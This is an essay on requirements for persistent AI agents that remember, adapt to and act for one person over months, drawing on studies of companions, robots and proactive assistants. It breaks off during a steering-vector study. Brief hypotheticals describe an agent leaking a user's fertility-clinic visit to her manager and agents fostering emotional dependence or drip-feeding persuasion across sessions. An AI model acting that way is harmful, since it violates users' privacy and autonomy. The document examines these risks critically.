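# Safety and comfort requirements for AI agents that interact with people over long periods

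## What a persistent agent is and why time matters

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps a memory of one person across many conversations, adapts to that person and can act for them, sometimes without being asked. It might manage someone's calendar, answer their routine email, order their shopping and hear about their day for months or years. Living with such an agent safely is different from living with it comfortably, which here means feeling at ease with it. A person can feel entirely at ease with an agent that is harming them, or dislike one that is doing them good.

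Time makes both questions harder than they are for a chatbot that answers once and forgets. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who mentions low mood ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may only mean that the user is curious about the subject or talking it through, but one mention a week for ten weeks may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same.

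Suppose a safety filter raises an alert at three mentions in a session, meaning one uninterrupted period of conversation. The filter flags the first user within minutes and never flags the second, because no session contains more than one mention. Giving the filter a longer record would fix only part of this. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that the model may gauge elapsed time by the volume of text and not by the calendar, so it could have all ten mentions available and still treat ten weeks as one long chat. The case is a thought experiment, and it could make the first user seem less worrying than the second, even though ten mentions in one night could be an acute crisis. But the dates clearly add information to the words. Somebody has to look at the trajectory, meaning the whole course of a person's interaction with an agent over many sessions, including changes in the person.

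### Memory, adaptation and the power to act

Memory across sessions lets an agent bring up in June what a person mentioned in March. Adaptation means that the agent changes its tone, its suggestions and what it leaves out for this one person as the record grows. The power to act means that it can carry out tasks without the person specifying each step. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related system, the "advanced AI assistant", which has a language interface and plans and executes sequences of actions for a user over an extended period, in line with the user's expectations.

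A one-off chatbot has no memory, adaptation or ability to act in any strong sense, and its mistakes mostly end with the session. A companion app such as Replika remembers and adapts, and its maker sells the bond itself, but the app may not be able to spend money or send messages on anyone's behalf. A household robot acts on the physical world, though a robot vacuum can do that for years without learning anything about its owner's life. A robot with all three properties would be a persistent agent, but having a body neither makes a system one nor rules it out.

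In practice, an agent designed for errands can also become a companion. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding and confides something painful to it in the hope of support. The tutor wasn't designed as a confidant, but it became one because it could hold a general conversation. The requirements should therefore not be limited to products sold as companions. An agent's ability to act may also deepen a bond. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that an agent could buy its user presents on special occasions, or attend a graduation through the user's smart glasses.

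The available usage figures are American and cover chatbot users, a much wider group than users of persistent agents. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about a quarter of US adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, including 12% who did so several times a day and 4% who did so almost constantly. Daily use was 34% among people aged 30 to 49 and 7% among those 65 and over. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports polling by Epoch AI, a research group, and the pollster Ipsos, in which the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

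These survey estimates disagree. Pew's daily figure for February is three times Epoch's near-daily figure for March. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, while Pew Research Center found that 51% did not use chatbots at all. Differences in wording and sampling presumably explain much of the disagreement, and a change within one survey series is more reliable than a comparison between two.

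Figures for emotional use vary even more. One in ten US adults told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five of those under 30, and The Next Web (2026) gives Pew's figure for companionship as 4%. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users reported significant emotional or social interactions with AI. People can easily have such interactions without thinking of them as companionship. Even the lowest of these figures, 4% of US adults, is roughly ten million people.

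### What counts as a requirement

Early writing on requirements for systems of this kind was mostly about abilities. A forum at Oxford in 2007 discussed "artificial companions", software or robots that would stay with their owners for long periods and learn their habits and wishes. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008), the forum's report, lists desirable features based partly on the Victorian lady's companion. An artificial companion should be discreet, cheerful, well informed about its owner's needs, modest about its own capabilities, and polite but firm when the owner's interest requires it. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman warned the forum that the detailed requirements were "not at all obvious".

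Sloman (2010) argued in *Requirements for Artificial Companions* that even a companion confined to a screen would sometimes need the visual, planning and problem-solving abilities of a helpful domestic robot, because it would have to advise people on what to do with physical objects and which devices to buy. Sloman judged many of those problems to be beyond the AI of the day. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, at least for conversation, and the harder question now is how a capable agent should treat the person it serves.

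The standard in *The Code That Binds Us* is the most useful starting point for that question. Manzini and colleagues ask what makes a relationship between a user and an AI assistant appropriate, and they deliberately use the word in the weak sense of "not inappropriate". A requirement is therefore a minimum standard that rules out some relationships and leaves each person to decide which of the others, if any, they want with an AI. This minimum standard has four parts.

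The relationship should benefit the user. It need not do so every time, but there is a presumptive case against it if it never does or if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. It should also support flourishing, which Manzini and colleagues understand as a person's growth into who they want to be. They distinguish the two because benefit concerns particular, short-term effects, while flourishing concerns the whole life over a longer time. The relationship should respect autonomy, the capacity to act on motives that are one's own. Consent therefore requires that the person is able to decide, is not coerced and knows the relevant facts. Finally, the relationship should show appropriate care, a commitment to meeting the person's needs.

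Care is the hardest of these to require of an AI system, which can only simulate caring if, as is usually assumed, it feels no concern for anyone. The duty therefore falls largely on the company behind it. Gabriel and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, accept this and say that both assistants and their developers must attend to user needs over a sustained period. They add that the developer is always a third party to the relationship, with goals that may not match the user's.

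One fair objection to the standard is that it takes values from relationships between humans, where both sides can gain or suffer, and applies them to a relationship where, on the same assumption, only one side can. Another is that it draws on Western ethics. Manzini and colleagues concede both points but defend the analogy as a starting point, because some of the risks arise where the two kinds of relationship differ. A more practical difficulty is that the four values have no units or time limit. Neither growth nor burdens that "consistently" outweigh benefits can be observed in one session, so applying the standard requires evidence of how a relationship develops over time.

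### An early warning from an exercise coach

Some of that evidence predates language models. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) defined "relational agents" as computational artefacts that aim to build long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. It used Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, as a cautionary example. Bickmore and Picard reasoned that Clippit must have done well in short tests, or Microsoft would not have released it, yet many people came to loathe it on repeated contact. Their claim about the tests is a guess, though a reasonable one, and the later dislike is hard to dispute.

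Bickmore and Picard then ran an experiment with 101 adults who wanted to exercise more. They randomly assigned them to one of three versions of a month-long programme of daily sessions. One group talked each day to Laura, an animated adviser who made small talk, expressed empathy, joked and referred back to earlier conversations. A second group used a version of Laura without most of this social behaviour, and a third had no adviser.

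The sociable Laura scored higher than the plainer one on nearly every measure of the relationship. Participants liked her more (5.2 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale) and felt a stronger bond with her. On the last day, 69% of them chose the more sentimental of the goodbyes on offer, against 35% in the group with the plainer Laura. Three people pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they exercised. Among the least active participants, those with either version of Laura exercised more in the final week than those without her. This is some evidence that having an adviser helps, but it does not show that a sociable adviser works better than a plain one.

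An agent can therefore become better liked without doing its user any more good, and this happened within thirty days. Bickmore and Picard thought their study was too short to detect real long-term changes in exercise. It was also small, and Laura used scripts that most participants found repetitive before the month ended. A current language model would not become repetitive so quickly. That could strengthen the bond, but it would not necessarily help the user more.

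### Four kinds of slow effect

Mitchell and colleagues call an effect "longitudinal" if it appears only over a long period of interaction or becomes more pronounced as the interaction continues. They sort these effects into four kinds.

| Kind | Effects | Why one session is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Human-like attachment to the AI; emotional reliance that crowds out other people | Bonds strengthen as the system remembers more; social habits shift only under sustained use |
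| Cognitive | Loss of skills; trust that outruns the system's reliability | Skills fade through lack of practice; habit gradually distorts judgement of the system |
| Epistemic | Entrenched delusions; converging opinions; persuasion in small doses; changes in goals and values | Context accumulates and small shifts compound |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems; compulsive use | Onset and escalation are visible only across a trajectory |

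The last column mixes two different problems. Skill loss takes time to develop, so there is nothing to find on the first day and only a longer study can detect it. Persuasion spread over fifty sessions is present from the start, but in amounts too small for a single-session detector to pick up. Detecting it requires a detector that reads across sessions, which a company with the logs could build now. Delusional reinforcement has some of both problems, since Mitchell and colleagues note that a system may handle the same content safely in a brief exchange and badly after a long history.

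The taxonomy lists what might go wrong but not how often. The evidence for its entries is uneven. For example, part of the evidence for skill loss comes from studies of satellite navigation and people's knowledge of routes. The taxonomy also leaves out slow benefits, such as gaining confidence over a year of practice with an agent. A fair study would have to be able to detect those too.

### What each kind of study can show

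A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. They can give one group a flattering version of a model and another group a plain one, keep everything else the same, and repeat the same questionnaires at fixed intervals. No other design gives such direct evidence of cause. But the setting is somewhat artificial, because participants talk to the system on a schedule and know their conversations are being logged. People willing to do this may also differ from everyone else.

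A panel survey gives the same people repeated questionnaires without assigning them to a treatment. If researchers measure distress and heavy AI use in spring and again in autumn, they can test whether spring distress predicts autumn use among people who started with similar use, and then test the reverse. If only the first prediction holds, heavy use looks more like a symptom of distress than a cause of it. Huang and colleagues applied this method, a cross-lagged panel model, to AI dependence among adolescents in 2024. It gives the order of events, which a single poll cannot. For example, Rainie and Anderson report that 39% of language-model users feel they are growing overly dependent on the systems for answers, but this measures only how people saw their own change at one moment. A panel survey can still mislead if a third factor, such as a divorce, raises both distress and use.

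Field studies record behaviour in everyday life, through diaries or logs of real conversations. They can cover far more people and topics than a trial, and old logs can cover long periods. But they can't separate the agent's effect from everything else going on in a person's life. Companies also hold most of the data, although some researchers now ask users to donate their chat histories.

In an abstention experiment, people who already use an agent stop for a while, and researchers compare them with similar people who continue. This helps show how settled users fare without the agent, which is hard to measure with the other designs. It cannot show what they would have been like had they never started, and if they do badly in the first two weeks, the only cause may be the disruption of a routine.

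Bickmore and Picard's study had something close to an abstention phase. Everyone lost the programme when the month ended, and the researchers measured exercise again two weeks later. The number of days a week with at least half an hour of activity fell from 6.2 to 3.7 in the group with the sociable Laura, and from 5.3 to 3.1 in the group that had never had an adviser. Since the two drops were similar, most of the decline in Laura's group probably came from the end of the programme as a whole, not from dependence on her. There is no way to isolate the effect of losing Laura, because nobody kept her for those two weeks.

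Gabriel and colleagues call for randomised trials of extended interaction with agents. The trials that Mitchell and colleagues review mostly lasted three or four weeks, and the longest they describe ran for twelve. Longer trials are difficult because participants drop out and each additional month costs money. Researchers also cannot ethically expose people for a year to behaviour that they expect to do harm. Simulated users avoid this ethical problem but become less realistic as the simulated time lengthens.

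Rising AI use also makes long trials harder to run. In a year-long trial, a comparison group without an agent would have to avoid AI for the whole year, but the share of American adults using it almost every day more than doubled between March and August 2026. Many people in the group would probably start using it anyway, and those who didn't would be increasingly unusual.

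## Comfort: living with an agent that remembers and acts unprompted

Someone who is comfortable living with an agent doesn't rehearse what to say in front of it and can leave it running while they cook, argue or sleep. Comfort is a state of the person, so researchers can measure it by asking people and by watching what they do, such as whether they mute the agent or leave the room to take a call. Safety, by contrast, depends on what the agent does and might do, whether or not anyone has noticed.

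A comfort requirement must specify that users are still at ease after somebody has told them plainly what the agent stores, sends and does. A good questionnaire score is not enough, because it would not distinguish this comfort from comfort that depends on not knowing. Suppose a woman having fertility treatment asks a pleasant, quick and unobtrusive agent to move a work meeting, and it explains the clash to her manager by naming the clinic. The agent has failed her badly, but she never sees the message and remains as comfortable as before. If a colleague mentions the clinic a week later, she will lose that comfort even though the agent has not changed.

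Suppose an agent never leaks anything, but it asks its user to confirm every purchase, comments on each draft email and reminds her to take her tablets in the middle of phone calls. These interruptions don't harm her, but after a fortnight she switches the agent off and loses the tablet reminders too. *Robotic Services Acceptance in Smart Environments With Older Adults* (Cavallo, Esposito et al., 2018) states that people abandon a third of all assistive technologies within a year because they do not accept them. That figure covers much more than AI, but it suggests that discomfort can lead people to lose the protection a device was meant to give.

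Robotics researchers often use a related term, perceived safety. *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of how people react to the look of four-legged robots, adopts a definition that combines the danger a user perceives with the user's comfort. Feeling comfortable and feeling safe do tend to go together. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), participants who felt calmer, more comfortable and better able to predict a robot also felt safer near it. But people can judge the main danger of a moving robot by seeing how close and how fast it is. An agent that forwards a medical detail gives no such sign, so its user's sense of safety is a poor guide to the actual risk.

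*Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) compared several behaviours on the same robot and found that likeability ratings failed to predict which one people preferred. Ratings of warmth and competence were better predictors.

Habit is the hardest to separate from comfort, because in both cases people don't seem to mind the agent. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), people reported their comfort after each of a series of close encounters with a robot. Most often their comfort had not changed since the last encounter, and the changes that did occur were small, which fits gradual habituation. Someone who has got used to a microphone may be at ease with it or may have forgotten it. Reminding them that it is there and asking again would help to tell which.

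### Whether comfort is only taste

Comfort varies in regular ways, which is one reason not to dismiss it as a matter of taste that has no place in a safety requirement. In *CALM* (2026), a robot approached 41 participants with its arm in one of four configurations, in two different spaces. Answers to five questions about comfort matched closely (a reliability score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency), so the questions seem to have measured one thing. In one of the spaces, average comfort varied with the arm's configuration, from 4.21 for the most comfortable to 2.94 for the least.

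*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) draws on earlier studies of smart speakers to argue that how much people welcome an interruption depends on its timing and usefulness, what they are doing, who they are with, and individual differences. A rule such as "three messages a day" would therefore suit hardly anyone. But a requirement can cover defaults and controls without prescribing how often an agent should interrupt.

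Comfort works better as a minimum requirement than as a goal to maximise. An agent that never raised an awkward subject would probably be very comfortable to live with, so a developer who maximised comfort scores would drift towards building one. Once an agent is tolerable to live with, making it more comfortable should not outweigh telling the person something they need to hear.

### What happens after the novelty wears off

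Early comfort is also a poor guide to later comfort. The best evidence comes from home robots, particularly a Dutch project that put a simple robot into 70 homes for up to six months. The robot, Karotz, was a 30-centimetre rabbit that read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and spoke random phrases. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) reports 97 interviews with 21 of the participants. The percentages below are shares of all the experiences interviewees described at each point.

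| Time since the robot arrived | People interviewed | Exploring what it does | Being used to it | Emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 21 | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Two weeks | 18 | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| One month | 17 | 15% | 13% | 2% |
| Two months | 13 | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Six months | 7 | 1% | 22% | 8% |

This is the novelty effect. People use and enjoy a device partly because it is new, and less so once it is familiar. In these homes, the effect began to fade at about one month and was gone by two months. Some people then found the robot boring. Others had made it part of their morning routine, and most of those still taking part at six months valued its company more than its usefulness.

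Those remaining seven were a third of the original group, and people who disliked the robot had mostly left by then. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), by the same three researchers and from the same project, reports that users' ratings dropped at first and later rose. The researchers attribute the rise to mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. That may be right, but dissatisfied users leaving could produce a similar curve.

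*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017) concludes from questionnaires and interviews about refusal and abandonment that enjoyment and ease of use attract people to a robot at first, while usefulness keeps them using it. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a study of robots that led learning activities at home, shows a similar pattern. In a fairly typical family, use of the jokes and dances fell away, while use of the core activities lasted better.

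People may also keep a device they no longer need. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, went back to 19 families four years after lending them a reading robot for preschool children. The children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 families still had it, as a keepsake, a music player or something like a retired member of the household. Owning a device, using it and being comfortable with it differ, so a company that counts active accounts measures use at most, not comfort.

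Novelty also affects how much we can conclude from a study. Research on living with robots has grown considerably since Leite, Martinho and Paiva (2013) surveyed it in *Social Robots for Long-Term Interaction*. Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 120 long-term studies in *Long-term interactions with social robots*, but they counted a study as long-term if the same users had more than three sessions across three consecutive days. On the Dutch timetable, a study could meet that definition while its participants were still exploring the device. Most of the recent studies of assistants that speak first ran for five days to three weeks, so they also mainly cover the early period.

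### Predictability

An agent is predictable if its user can say roughly what it will do and when it will stay quiet. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distils 106 papers into 14 principles, grouped by stage: at the start, during interaction, over time and when things go wrong. One principle puts consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can work around consistent errors but not random ones. For example, if an agent always allows too little time for the drive to the airport, its user learns to add twenty minutes.

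The ranking relies heavily on experiments in real-time collaboration, including a game, so it would be unwise to apply it everywhere. An agent can be predictable and still act wrongly, for example by always emailing the wrong person. Complete regularity also has a drawback. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that more structured protocols made agents more useful but less likeable over repeated interactions.

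Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, tested a much less regular agent. Auri is a companion on a messaging platform that keeps running scores for its own simulated energy and mood. The scores affect its tone and what it supposedly does next, such as studying or going to a concert. It posts updates about its day and starts conversations. In a 21-day trial with 96 people aged 18 to 26, the design made Auri seem more natural and coherent, but the trial also revealed a tension between stability and variety.

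Users can evidently be comfortable with an agent whose behavior varies, as long as the variation fits a coherent character. But a coherent character does not make an agent's actions predictable. A user may understand that Auri is "tired" today without knowing whether it will send a message at midnight. When an agent has access to a bank account, knowing what it will do matters far more than understanding its mood.

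A requirement for predictability could have two parts. First, the agent should come with a short, plain-language list of everything it may do unasked, and a month's log should show no unasked actions outside the list. Second, the person should be able to use the list to predict what the agent will do. To test this, an evaluator could take ten situations from the log, ask the person what the agent did in each, and fail the agent if most of the answers are wrong. An agent that adapts will change, partly because its memory keeps growing, so the person needs to see any change to the list before it takes effect.

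### When and how often the agent speaks first

Unprompted help can be correct and still unwelcome. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with PEARL, an assistant that commented as they made their moves. Four objected to being interrupted, but rarely to the advice itself. One said PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it." Several of the same players valued its explanations when they had asked for them. People had much the same complaint about Clippit's interruptions, but PEARL's help is often good.

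Timing seems to explain a lot of it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study of 18 users in which timing accounted for 40% of the variation in whether they accepted a suggestion. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered suitable as at unsuitable ones. Suitable moments included those after they had expressed frustration, and unsuitable ones included the middle of a task. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 interventions over five days and found programmers more receptive once they had finished a piece of code. In a one-week trial reported in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers judged timing by whether the help fitted what they were trying to do at that moment.

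An agent generally has to observe people closely to time its help well, because the time of day doesn't show what they are trying to do. *Pro²Assist* (2026) uses first-person video and other sensors to follow its user's progress through a practical task. Of 20 participants, 95% rated its timing as acceptable or excellent. But it made mistakes, such as telling one participant to move on while they were scooping peanut butter and wanted more. A participant who already knew the task found it tiresome to wait for instructions on a simple step.

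*ProAgent* (2025), another assistant that works from sensor data, also had 20 participants. They preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time or a price comparison, to being asked whether they needed help. They generally liked the assistant, but 90% had never used a proactive one before, so novelty may have raised their ratings. In both studies the ratings came from the people the device was helping, so neither shows how a flatmate would feel about having it in a shared kitchen.

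An agent that speaks at set times of day needs to observe the user less, but its conversations can still go badly. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) studied a similar arrangement, in which a coaching agent started conversations about daily planning and reflection with 12 graduate students. They had 336 conversations in two weeks, and enough broke down that the breakdowns became a main subject of the analysis.

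By default, an agent should stay silent unless waiting would leave the person worse off, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues recommend. To make this checkable, the agent should log every unprompted contact and whether the person engaged with it, dismissed it or ignored it, the same three responses that the study of programmers recorded. If the share dismissed or ignored stays above a limit the person has chosen, the agent should speak less often. A mute command should take effect at once and last until the person lifts it. Some messages need an exemption, because if the person ignores a reminder about heart medication, the agent may have reason to repeat it. The person should choose these exemptions in advance, so that a company can't exempt its marketing by labelling it urgent.

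### What it remembers, and forgetting on request

An agent's memory can make it intrusive as well as tactful. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) imagines a care robot that has learned that Sally, who is 96, gets anxious in the evenings, accepts reminders only after a favourite song, and hasn't mentioned her daughter for two weeks. Knowing about the song helps the robot make its reminders more bearable. But Sally's silence about her daughter might reveal a family rift that she never told the robot about.

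Control over memory has to include what the agent has inferred as well as what the person said. *Social Telepresence Robots* quotes a rule that the computer scientist Laurence Devillers proposed for robots in 2017: "You will forget everything I ask you to forget." This rule is hard to carry out. Auri, for example, condenses old conversations into summaries grouped by time and topic, and what users say also alters its simulated mood. Deleting a conversation would leave both the summary and the altered mood in place unless the deletion covered them too.

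Zhu and colleagues' principles would add further layers by having agents store people's goals and values and turn experience into updated rules for behaviour. This would probably make an agent more helpful, but a supposedly forgotten fact could survive in any of the added layers. Three evaluators rated nine deployed agents against the principles on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed), and the principle about storing goals and values averaged −0.50. Each agent took about an hour and a half to assess, including a stage in which the evaluators acted as returning users, so this is thin evidence about memory over months. It does suggest that current products are weak at remembering what matters to people, which is a separate issue from how well they forget it.

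To test forgetting, an evaluator can tell the agent something distinctive, such as a walnut allergy, let it use the fact for a few weeks and then ask it to forget. Over later sessions, the evaluator asks for recipes, restaurant bookings and a summary of what the agent knows. If the agent still leaves walnuts out of recipes that would normally include them, it is still acting on the allergy, even if it has deleted the record. People should also be able to see everything the agent holds about them, including its guesses, because they can't ask it to forget something they don't know it has.

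### Partners, children and guests

An agent's user has at least had a chance to read the terms, unlike other people in the room. In a Slate (2017) essay, the writer brought home a smart speaker, but two housemates refused to have it in the living room because it could spy on them. The box ended up under the writer's bed. They could settle it that way because the speaker was visible and not yet plugged in. An agent on someone's phone or glasses is much easier to bring into a room without anyone else having a say.

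Research has tended to overlook these other people. Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues note in *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy* that studies of smart homes have mainly treated privacy as an individual matter, even though people share homes. The Dutch interviews had a similar limitation, since one person from each household described their own experiences and answered only a few questions about everyone else's opinions.

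*Integrating Perceptions* compared people who interacted with a robot with people who only watched. The two groups differed moderately in how safe they felt (an effect size of 0.36). Bystanders consistently kept to large safety margins, while those who interacted with it varied more. Average perceived safety stayed about the same with repeated exposure. The study concerned physical safety, so it doesn't show how guests feel about a microphone, but it does give good reason not to assume that everyone is comfortable because the user is. Bystanders can also step back from a robot they dislike, but stepping back does little to avoid a device that hears the whole room.

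Anyone in the home should be able to find out whether the agent is listening, and to stop it, without an account or the owner's help. The agent should not add what they say to a profile of them or of the owner unless they agree. Testers could check this by having a visitor say something memorable and then asking the agent about it from the owner's account. A parent can consent for a four-year-old, but a fifteen-year-old has a fair claim to some privacy, even from the parent. Luria, Zheng and colleagues raise a more basic question in *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, which is whether one shared agent should have access to several people's information at all.

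### An overheard quarrel

Suppose Ruth has an agent on a kitchen speaker and has agreed to let it listen for things it can help with. Tom, who lives with her, hasn't agreed to any of this. One evening they quarrel, and Tom says he stopped paying into their joint savings in March. The agent could speak now, store what it has heard or mention it later.

The agent should not speak. Nobody is in danger, nothing will be lost by waiting, and the middle of a quarrel is about the worst time for a suggestion.

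Storage is harder because Ruth's permission doesn't cover facts about Tom, so the agent should keep no record of the quarrel by default. But if they quarrel every week for ten weeks, the agent will treat each quarrel as the first and miss the kind of slow pattern that Mitchell and colleagues worry about. Keeping only a count would recover some of the pattern, but that would also be a secret record of Tom's home life. It seems better to lose the pattern unless both of them have chosen to keep it. Ruth can still tell the agent about the quarrel herself, and it can then remember her account as it would anything else she tells it.

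The next morning she asks it to book a holiday and pay from the joint savings. It no longer has Tom's remark, so it can't warn her based on that. But she has given it permission to see the balance, so it can check that and still give her the useful part of the warning, that there isn't enough money.

If Tom had threatened to hurt Ruth, her safety would outweigh his privacy and everyone's comfort. The right action still wouldn't be obvious, because a voice from the speaker might make him angrier and he might see a silent message on her phone. Ruth can judge these risks better than the agent can, so it should ask her privately during set-up what she would want it to do.

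### What ISO 13482 covers

The existing safety standard closest to these questions is ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, is listed in DIN's *Robotics* listing as "Safety requirements for personal care robots". The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval and will replace it.

An earlier draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), requires makers to eliminate a robot's significant hazards or reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Most of these hazards are physical, such as batteries, hot surfaces, noise, falls and collisions. Under the draft, makers address many of them by first trying to design the hazard out, then adding safeguards, then informing users of the risk, and finally verifying the result. The draft also has subclauses on mental stress, autonomous decisions and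 people's awareness of the robot. Its clauses on cyber security and data protection have no equivalent in the edition now in force.

The same steps would suit interruption well. The agent would be silent by default and have a mute command, and users would get a plain list of what it may do unasked and a log to check its actions against that list. But the draft limits its scope "primarily to human safety", and none of its headings deals with interruption, forgetting on request or the consent of other people in the home. It also excludes robots that are toys or medical devices. A talking rabbit sold as a toy would fall outside the standard, and so would an agent that runs on a phone.

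## Dependence: when needing an agent becomes a harm

A person depends on an agent if they would find it hard to do without it, whether or not that is bad for them. A usage log can't establish this, because it doesn't show what would happen if the agent were gone. Someone who asks an agent forty cooking questions a week could manage with a cookbook, while someone who uses one only once a year, to renew a disability benefit, might lose the benefit without it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes a similar point about company: people who use an agent a similar amount may casually enjoy it, turn to it for extra reassurance or rely on it as a central way of managing distress.

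Reliance means acting on an agent's output or leaving a task to it. A commuter can rely on an agent for every train time without depending on it, because the station has a departure board. Attachment, at least in psychology, is narrower than fondness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of an attachment bond: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, explores the world with more confidence because of them, and suffers when separated. People can depend on a payroll system without being attached to it. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or carrying on despite real harm, so someone with type 1 diabetes can depend completely on insulin without being addicted to it.

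### Glasses, a guide dog, a friend and an only confidant

A very short-sighted driver depends on her glasses more than most people will ever depend on software, and nobody thinks this is bad for her. She would choose to wear them again, and any optician can replace them. Wearing them hasn't damaged her eyes, so without them she would see no worse than she did before she got them.

A person who depends on a guide dog may love it and grieve when it retires, so strong feeling is evidently not what makes dependence harmful. The dog also gets its owner out of the house and into conversations with strangers. An agent that did the same person's shopping might be just as useful but keep them at home, where they would talk to fewer people.

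People depend heavily on close friends too, and most would think less of a life without that. But an agent that is always available doesn't push a person towards having other friends, as a close friend does by getting tired, disagreeing, going on holiday and having troubles of her own.

The hardest case is a person whose only confidant is an agent. Walter is 81 and housebound. A carer comes for twenty minutes each morning, his sister died last year, and every evening he talks to an agent about the cricket and sometimes about her. He would be desolate without it, but it has replaced nobody and he is glad to have it, so taking it away to cure his dependence would be cruel. His trouble is that he has no one else. The dependence still leaves him exposed, because a company he has never dealt with can raise the price or close the service. The dependence would start to harm him if he turned down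 a volunteer visitor because the agent was easier company, or if the council cut his care visits because he had someone to talk to.

### The argument that dependence harms

The argument starts from the premise that dependence is not harmful in itself, and adds three conditions, any one of which is supposed to make it harmful. The example of glasses supports the premise, but glasses belong to the person wearing them. A tenant whose landlord can evict him at will has lost something even if the landlord never does it, and a person who needs an agent is in a similar position with the company behind it. This is a good objection to depending on a company with unchecked power, but the remedy is to give people rights against the company, and the premise about dependence itself remains mostly intact.

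**The person would not endorse it.** A woman may notice that she can no longer answer her daughter's messages without asking an agent for a draft. If she hates this, something has gone wrong for her, even if every draft was good. But dependence can also make a person approve of it. If months of use have changed whom she prefers to talk to, her approval is partly a result of that use. People also sometimes reject dependence that helps them, as some do with hearing aids and walking frames. Asking her at the start what she wants to avoid, and again after a break from the agent, would help, but her two answers may differ, and it is not obvious which to trust.

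**Dependence crowds out alternatives.** This shows harm only if the person values those alternatives for their own sake or would need them if the agent failed. Almost everything crowds out alternatives, and losing them isn't always harmful. Washing machines replaced communal laundries, and a person may be better off without a friend who belittled them. Even with this restriction, the premise doesn't apply to Walter, because he had no alternatives left to lose.

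**The harm of withdrawal exceeds the benefit of use.** A fairer version of this test compares the person after losing the agent with how they would have been had they never started using it, and allows for how likely the loss is. The crude version would condemn friendship, because bereavement can hurt for years. Glasses pass the fairer test easily. An agent may not, if its user has let friendships and skills lapse in the meantime, and over ten years the loss of any one product is quite likely. The test is still hard to apply in practice, because nobody can observe how the person would have lived without the agent.

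Crowding out probably matters most for a persistent agent, because it makes the other two conditions worse. People who still have friends to talk to and other ways of getting things done lose less if the agent goes away, and they can compare the agent with these alternatives when they decide whether they are happy to need it.

### Liking and wanting

A person who keeps wanting a habit after they have stopped enjoying it might not endorse it. Addiction researchers call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek or continue it "wanting". The two usually rise and fall together, but they can separate, as when a gambler no longer enjoys gambling but can't stop. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a month with a friendly AI model would cause wanting and liking to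 separate.

The "dose" in Kirk and colleagues' experiment was relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour by which an AI system invites a personal bond, such as claiming feelings, talking about itself or showing a personal stake in the user's life. They controlled it with a steering vector. A language model converts text into lists of numbers and processes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at a chosen layer to push the model's replies towards a trait. The team trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, so that adding the vector made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cool ones more likely.

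They then multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as released, and at 1 it was at its most personal. They used a vector instead of a simpler written instruction to be friendly because users can talk a model out of following an instruction. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the model becoming more personal in even steps and that it stayed coherent.

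The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, selected to resemble the census population. Each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

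| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking versions minus relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
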